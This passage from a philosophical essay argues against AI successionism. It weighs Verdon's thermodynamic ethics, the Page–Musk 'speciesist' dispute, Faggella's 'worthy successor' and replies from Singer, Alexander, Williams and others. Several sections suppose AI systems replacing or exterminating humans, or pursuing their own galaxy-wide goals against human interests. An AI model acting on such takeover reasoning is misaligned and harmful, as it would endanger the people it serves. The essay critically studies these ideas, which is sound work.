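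A related reply is that systems built for growth and replication will make up more of the future. Verdon concluded that "we should aim to maximize our current mutual information with the future". Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, so this roughly means that people should resemble whatever will be common. This is poor advice, because what is common may be awful. Verdon doesn't follow it himself. He told Fridman that a few companies and a government might seize control of AI, which he considers much more likely than the disasters that AI "doomers" describe. He called that outcome "the darkest timeline" and wants to prevent it, and he would presumably still think it bad if he were certain it would happen.

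He came closest to stating the missing value premise openly when he said of thermodynamic adaptation that "that process is good and we should keep it going", and called this the movement's core thesis. He told Fridman that we should extend the process beyond Earth because it "brought us here". The asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs also brought us here, by making room for mammals, but that is no reason to want more asteroid impacts.

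*The Beginning and the End* (2013) attempts a more systematic defence of an ethics based on energy and organisation, which it calls "thermoethics". It treats the naturalistic fallacy as unavoidable, so that people can only choose between better and worse ways of committing it. This is right if it means that every ethics has to connect facts to values somewhere, but thermoethics still has to show that its own connection is one of the better ones. The work also concedes that people living through a crisis can hardly tell whether it will lead to something better or only to destruction. That uncertainty is a serious weakness in a guide to action, and it affects e/acc too.

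Verdon's best reply appeals to the value of consciousness rather than to thermodynamics. He spoke to Fridman of "the preciousness of consciousness" and of a responsibility to spread it, because "the options are to grow or die". He also mentioned a duty to the future humans whom a larger civilisation could support. The claim that conscious life is good and that people should preserve and extend it does work as a bridge premise, and it is plausible. But it supports a handover to AI successors only if they would be conscious. Verdon and bayeslord say there is no need to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, which would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. They offer no evidence for this. Competition rewards systems for getting resources, and nobody knows whether consciousness helps with that. If it doesn't, acceleration could fill the galaxy with unconscious machines and leave no conscious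 life. Someone who cares about consciousness should want to settle whether the successors would be conscious before any handover.

Fridman also asked Verdon about Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Verdon replied that the market will select AIs that are useful to people, much as people turned wolves into dogs. That pressure exists as long as humans are the customers, but it weakens as AIs make more of the decisions about what to buy and build. People also domesticated dogs by controlling which animals bred, rather than by letting evolution take its course. Verdon also said that whoever deploys an AI should be liable for the harm it does. Liability works well for ordinary accidents, but it works badly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and it can't work for one that leaves nobody alive to sue.

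### What a year's delay costs

Verdon's remaining argument is that stopping AI out of fear would throw away its potential benefits, which he described to Fridman as "unimaginable". The benefits may well be enormous, but that is a reason to protect them, and doing so may take time. Hendrycks made this point in 2023, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Someone who cares only about how much of the universe intelligence eventually fills has reason to accept a long delay if it reduces the risk of losing everything. Suppose that an expanding civilisation could last a billion years, a cautious figure given that the smallest stars burn for trillions. If a year's delay shortens that span by a year, it loses a billionth of the total. Cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point gains a hundredth of the total, ten million times as much. Bostrom reached a similar figure in 2003,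 estimating that such a cut would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Even if the civilisation would last only a million years, the same cut would justify waiting ten thousand.

An accelerationist can correctly object that, by this measure, an AI that replaced humanity and then spread through space would not be a total loss. The total losses are outcomes in which expansion never happens, such as a war or an engineered plague that ends civilisation before any successor can sustain itself. Anyone who values conscious life must also count futures in which the successors feel nothing. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the combined risk of these outcomes by more than one in a billion.

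A better objection is that waiting is also risky. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years, so the chance that a natural disaster will wipe them out in any given year is unlikely to be much above one in 100,000. Even that is ten thousand times the loss from the delay itself, and human-made dangers such as nuclear war probably add to the risk. A pause would also be harmful if enforcing it helped a few people take permanent control, as Verdon fears. These are good reasons to be careful about how to slow down. They also turn the dispute into one about which policy is less likely to end in disaster, and the second law is irrelevant to that question.

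About 60 million people die every year, and if AI would soon cure the diseases that kill many of them, delaying it by a year would mean many preventable deaths. But this argument rests on the value of human lives, so anyone who accepts it must also consider the eight billion people who would be at risk if the technology went wrong.

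## Larry Page's charge of speciesism and the case for succession without nature

Larry Page reportedly argued for welcoming AI successors by calling digital life the next step in evolution and calling Elon Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans. The claim about evolution appeals to nature, but the charge of speciesism appeals to fairness and so needs a separate answer.

### The quarrel and its witnesses

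The physicist Max Tegmark gives the most detailed eyewitness account in *Life 3.0* (2017). He describes a party that Musk and his then wife gave in California's Napa Valley on 18 July 2015, where Page and Musk argued about AI into the early hours while a growing circle of guests listened. According to Tegmark, Page held that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that things will almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. Page thought that life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk "specieist", meaning that he treated some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon.

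Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation that drew on accounts from two of the guests, also date the quarrel to July 2015. In their version, Page predicted that humans would merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Walter Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, before Google bought the AI company DeepMind, and presents it as the reason Musk tried to stop the sale. The 2015 date has better support, because Tegmark was there, names the day and published his account two years later. But Musk and Page often discussed AI late at night, and may well have had the same argument more than once.

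Musk's own accounts vary. Futurism reported that on television in April 2023 he recalled long talks about AI safety at Page's house in Palo Alto. He told the story again under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he described a meeting in 2015, and The Ringer (2026) reports that he told the jury about a conversation at Page's home. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

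That is the most damaging remark in any version, and Musk is the only source for it. He had a motive to make the story striking, since it explained why he had wanted OpenAI to be a non-profit, which was central to his case. He has also given different reasons for the end of the friendship. Metz and colleagues quote him calling the insult "the last straw", but Thier (2023), in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, quotes him saying that Page stopped seeing him because he had hired the researcher Ilya Sutskever away from Google. Page does not seem to have publicly given his own version. He very probably did call Musk a speciesist, but it is much less certain that he was content for humanity to die out.

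### Evolution and fairness

The phrase "natural and desirable" is Tegmark's summary, and Page may never have used it. Nor does it mean that digital life is desirable because it is natural. Page could have thought it desirable for another reason, such as his belief that life should fill the galaxy. In Isaacson's version, which is worse for Page, he asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans, and adds that it would simply be the next stage of evolution. If that was his reason for not minding, it is an appeal to nature, and a bad one. His prediction that the best would win has the same weakness as Sutton's remark that whoever wins should win, because "best" may mean only "best at winning".

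The charge of speciesism works differently:

1. It is wrong to give a being's interests less weight merely because of its species or what it is made of.
2. Some digital minds will have interests.
3. So it will be wrong to give those interests less weight merely because the minds are digital.

This argument doesn't mention evolution and opens with an explicit value claim, so proving that evolution has no moral authority would not weaken it.

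The charge of speciesism conflicts with Page's claim that AI is the next step in evolution. If it makes no moral difference whether a mind evolved or was built in a data centre, then being the next step in evolution can't count in an AI's favour. Being artificial can't count against it either, and people who dismiss AIs' interests because AIs are unnatural are also appealing to nature.

### What Singer's argument requires

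The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that racists give less weight to the interests of people of other races, and that most humans treat animals similarly. He proposed giving equal weight to equal interests, so that a given amount of pain matters as much in a pig as in a person. Hardly anyone thinks that a newborn baby's pain matters less than an adult pig's, even though the baby is less intelligent. This counts against the obvious reply that humans matter more because they are more intelligent.

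Page's charge of speciesism applies to AIs only if they have interests. Singer held that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does not wrong it, because nothing he does can matter to the stone. The charge against Musk therefore depends heavily on whether digital minds would be conscious. But when Tegmark discussed with Page at dinner whether machines would necessarily be conscious, Page called the issue a red herring. In Isaacson's account, Page makes the better argument that consciousness would be just as valuable in a machine as in a human. That is plausible, but it applies only to conscious machines. Some philosophers think that a being with desires has interests even if it has no feelings. They would still have to explain why an AI has desires in the relevant sense and a thermostat doesn't.

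Singer's argument also undermines the idea, which successionists often rely on, that greater intelligence would make an AI a higher sort of being to which humans should give way. If a baby's pain counts as much as a professor's, then a superintelligent AI's pain counts no more than a human's, though its intelligence might give it more interests, or more complicated ones.

Even if AIs have interests that deserve equal weight, it doesn't follow that they should replace humans, because human interests would still count fully, and eight billion people have a strong interest in staying alive. Equal treatment could require humans to make room for AIs, but it wouldn't justify getting rid of the people already here. Musk was also asking for safeguards on AIs that did not yet exist, and deciding not to build a certain kind of mind is no more discriminatory than deciding not to have a child.

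Successionists can argue for replacing humans by adding the premises that people should maximise total well-being, that possible beings count towards the total as much as actual ones, and that a large enough gain justifies killing. If the resources that keep one human alive could run a thousand equally happy digital minds, each swap would multiply well-being by a thousand. But these premises would also justify killing one human to make room for two slightly happier humans, and someone who refuses to do that is not a speciesist. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer himself resisted treating self-aware beings as replaceable, because they have plans and wishes for their own futures.

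Without the extra premises, two recent arguments from impartiality don't justify replacing humanity with AI. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett calls it "largely arbitrary and baseless" to privilege human values over AI values from an impartial point of view. He would bring even unaligned AIs, whose values differ from those of humans, into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as people do with their children. Under this proposal, humans would share power with AIs and still have rights. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues, as accelerationists also can, that AIs which drove humans to extinction might still build a great civilisation. That could make extinction by AI less bad than extinction by asteroid, but it doesn't make it acceptable, because humans would still have grounds to object to being killed.

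### What would make a successor worthy

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, bases his case for succession directly on what is valuable. He coined the term "worthy successor" for an AI so valuable that humans should want it to take over the future. In September 2025, he organised an invitation-only symposium on the idea in New York. According to Vox, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. There he compared consciousness to a flame, possibly the most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to a torch that carries it. He suggested that people should let AI carry the flame if it could do so much farther and feel kinds of bliss that humans can't imagine.

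This argument rests on a claim about value, so the charge of fallacy does not apply to it. Most of Faggella's opponents accept his premise that consciousness is precious, but they can dispute that it justifies a handover to AI. A flame can light another torch without going out, so his comparison of consciousness to a flame supports having conscious AIs as well as humans, at least until the two compete for something both need. Faggella also values "potentia", roughly the range of powers that let living things survive and do more. Such powers are good or bad depending on their use, and a cruel AI could have many of them.

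One guest at the symposium, a researcher at a major AI company, was untroubled by the idea of human extinction. He told Vox's reporter that the human spirit would live on in a sense because developers had trained AIs on human text. But few authors would accept the survival of their books as compensation for being killed.

Much of Faggella's case concerns who should steer the future. An AI could do that while humans went on living, so the case for letting AIs govern does not by itself justify letting humans die out.

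In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander asks what qualities a successor would need for him to accept it. He imagines two futures. In one, AIs resemble humans but are smarter, live alongside them in peace, and eventually settle the galaxy, where they make art and argue about politics. In the other, an AI that feels nothing kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Page's general defence of digital life applies equally to both, though almost anyone would distinguish between them.

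Alexander would want AI successors to be conscious, because the disappearance of consciousness from the universe might be a total loss. He would also want them to be separate individuals rather than a hive mind, and to care about art, philosophy and science for their own sake. He doubts that any of this is guaranteed. Any AI with a goal will study physics because physics is useful, but human music may be a by-product of how human brains work, and training an AI ruthlessly for some goal could eliminate such by-products.

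Alexander doubts Page's prediction that humans would merge with machines, though a merger might seem to avoid the problem. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a human working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If other kinds of work go the same way, a merged mind would soon be worse than a pure AI, and the human part would survive only if someone wanted to keep it for its own sake.

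Alexander would still object to a successor that met every condition. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and are conscious individuals with hopes of their own. Alexander thinks people should stop them if they can, and he bets that even Page would agree. He adds that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He concludes that basic rights to life, liberty and property come first, and that he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace humans by force.

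This is a strong argument against violent replacement, and it is impartial, since it would also protect peaceful aliens from humans. It applies less to a slow decline. In Alexander's happier story, humans may die out because they come to prefer robots to human partners. That need not violate anyone's rights, so anyone who considers it a loss needs another argument.

### Taking humanity's side

Bernard Williams defended favouring humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He thought nothing matters to the universe, so humans do not matter more to it than anything else does. But they matter more *to us*, and he saw no need for further justification. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who had concluded, after careful study, that the world would be better without humans. Williams thought the only question left then would be which side a person was on.

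Williams also denied that favouring humans is like racism. People treat "he's a human being" as a sufficient reason for rescuing someone. Racists, he observed, seldom rest their case on skin colour alone, and usually invent claims about the other group's intelligence or character. This difference is real but doesn't settle the matter, because a racist who dropped those claims and simply asked which side people were on would still be wrong. Loyalty to a group can be a good reason only within limits, which Williams's question leaves unspecified.

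The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the idea that an AI could be morally better than humans in a pure, universal sense. She holds that morality grows out of a particular form of life, and humans are vulnerable, social animals who depend on one another. Honesty and mercy matter to beings that others can deceive and hurt. It would be odd to rank a mind that nobody could hurt above humans for being better at human morality. But this view allows that AIs could have a good way of life of their own, and some moral claims seem to apply across forms of life. For example, torturing an octopus is wrong, even though octopuses live almost nothing like humans.

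In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She objects to succession because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their places. This is a good reply to an argument from value because it allows that the replacements might be better. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen similarly argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even when they could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. On this view, a museum shouldn't destroy a good painting to make canvas for a better one. Cohen's reason doesn't depend on kinship, so someone who isn't human could also accept it as a reason to keep humanity.

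The writer Rudolf Laine defends loyalty more combatively, arguing that people may protect themselves and pursue their own goals without first proving that those goals are best for the universe. That seems right in ordinary life, where nobody has to show that their survival is optimal before stepping out of the way of a car.

### When AIs take their own side

Successionists can reply that if humans may favour their own kind, so may AIs. An AI could claim the same right to pursue its goals without justifying them, and if those goals covered the whole galaxy, it would have no reason to leave humans any of it. On this view, if each side appeals only to loyalty, the stronger side will decide the future.

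The reply is effective against unlimited loyalty, but most people accept a more limited kind. Parents may spend money on their own child's piano lessons while other children have none, but may not steal another child's medicine. Similarly, humans may prefer that humanity has a future and decline to build AIs that would threaten it, but may not torture AIs for fun. AIs may care more about one another than about humans, but may not exterminate humans. Two groups that accept these limits have reason to bargain over what they share, and neither has a duty to disappear.

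A philosophical argument would not stop an AI that ignored the limits, but it would not stop a human invader either. That is a reason to take precautions before building such an AI, while humans still have the choice.

Loyalty also doesn't rule out every kind of succession. Some people may come to love particular AIs and think of them as their descendants, and others may replace parts of their own brains. Vox points out that "human" has never been a fixed category, and quotes Vallor calling the older view "the naive version of humanism". Defenders of humanity therefore have to say whom they are loyal to. Loyalty to the people now alive and the children they hope to have is more convincing than loyalty to a particular set of genes. People who prefer an AI heir may choose one for themselves, but not for others.

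### The drive to survive

Defenders of humanity sometimes also appeal to nature. They argue that humans should fight to survive because every species does, or that wanting humans to go extinct must be wrong because it is unnatural. Both arguments fail for the same reason as the successionist's. Evolution gave humans a drive to survive, but it also gave many of them a readiness to fear and attack strangers, and nobody should trust that impulse just because it evolved.

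Panickssery comes close to appealing to nature when she writes that her preference for her own kind is "hardwired in me from biology". If she means that biology justifies the preference, she makes the mistake that critics find in Page. On a more charitable reading, biology only explains where the preference came from, and the example of her family is meant to show that it is reasonable. That origin doesn't discredit the preference, just as having evolved doesn't discredit parental love.

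The defence works better without the drive to survive:

1. Billions of people want to go on living, and many want their children and grandchildren to have a future.
2. It is wrong to kill people, or to take away their power over their own lives, merely because someone else would make better use of the world.
3. So it would be wrong to replace them against their will.

The second line is a bridge premise that doesn't depend on where humans came from, though a strict believer in maximising total well-being will reject it. It would hold equally well if humans had been made in a factory, and it would protect AIs that had wishes of the same kind. It doesn't require humanity to last forever. If everyone freely decided to have no more children and leave the Earth to their machines, this argument would give nobody a right to stop them, though Cohen's might still give them a reason to reconsider.
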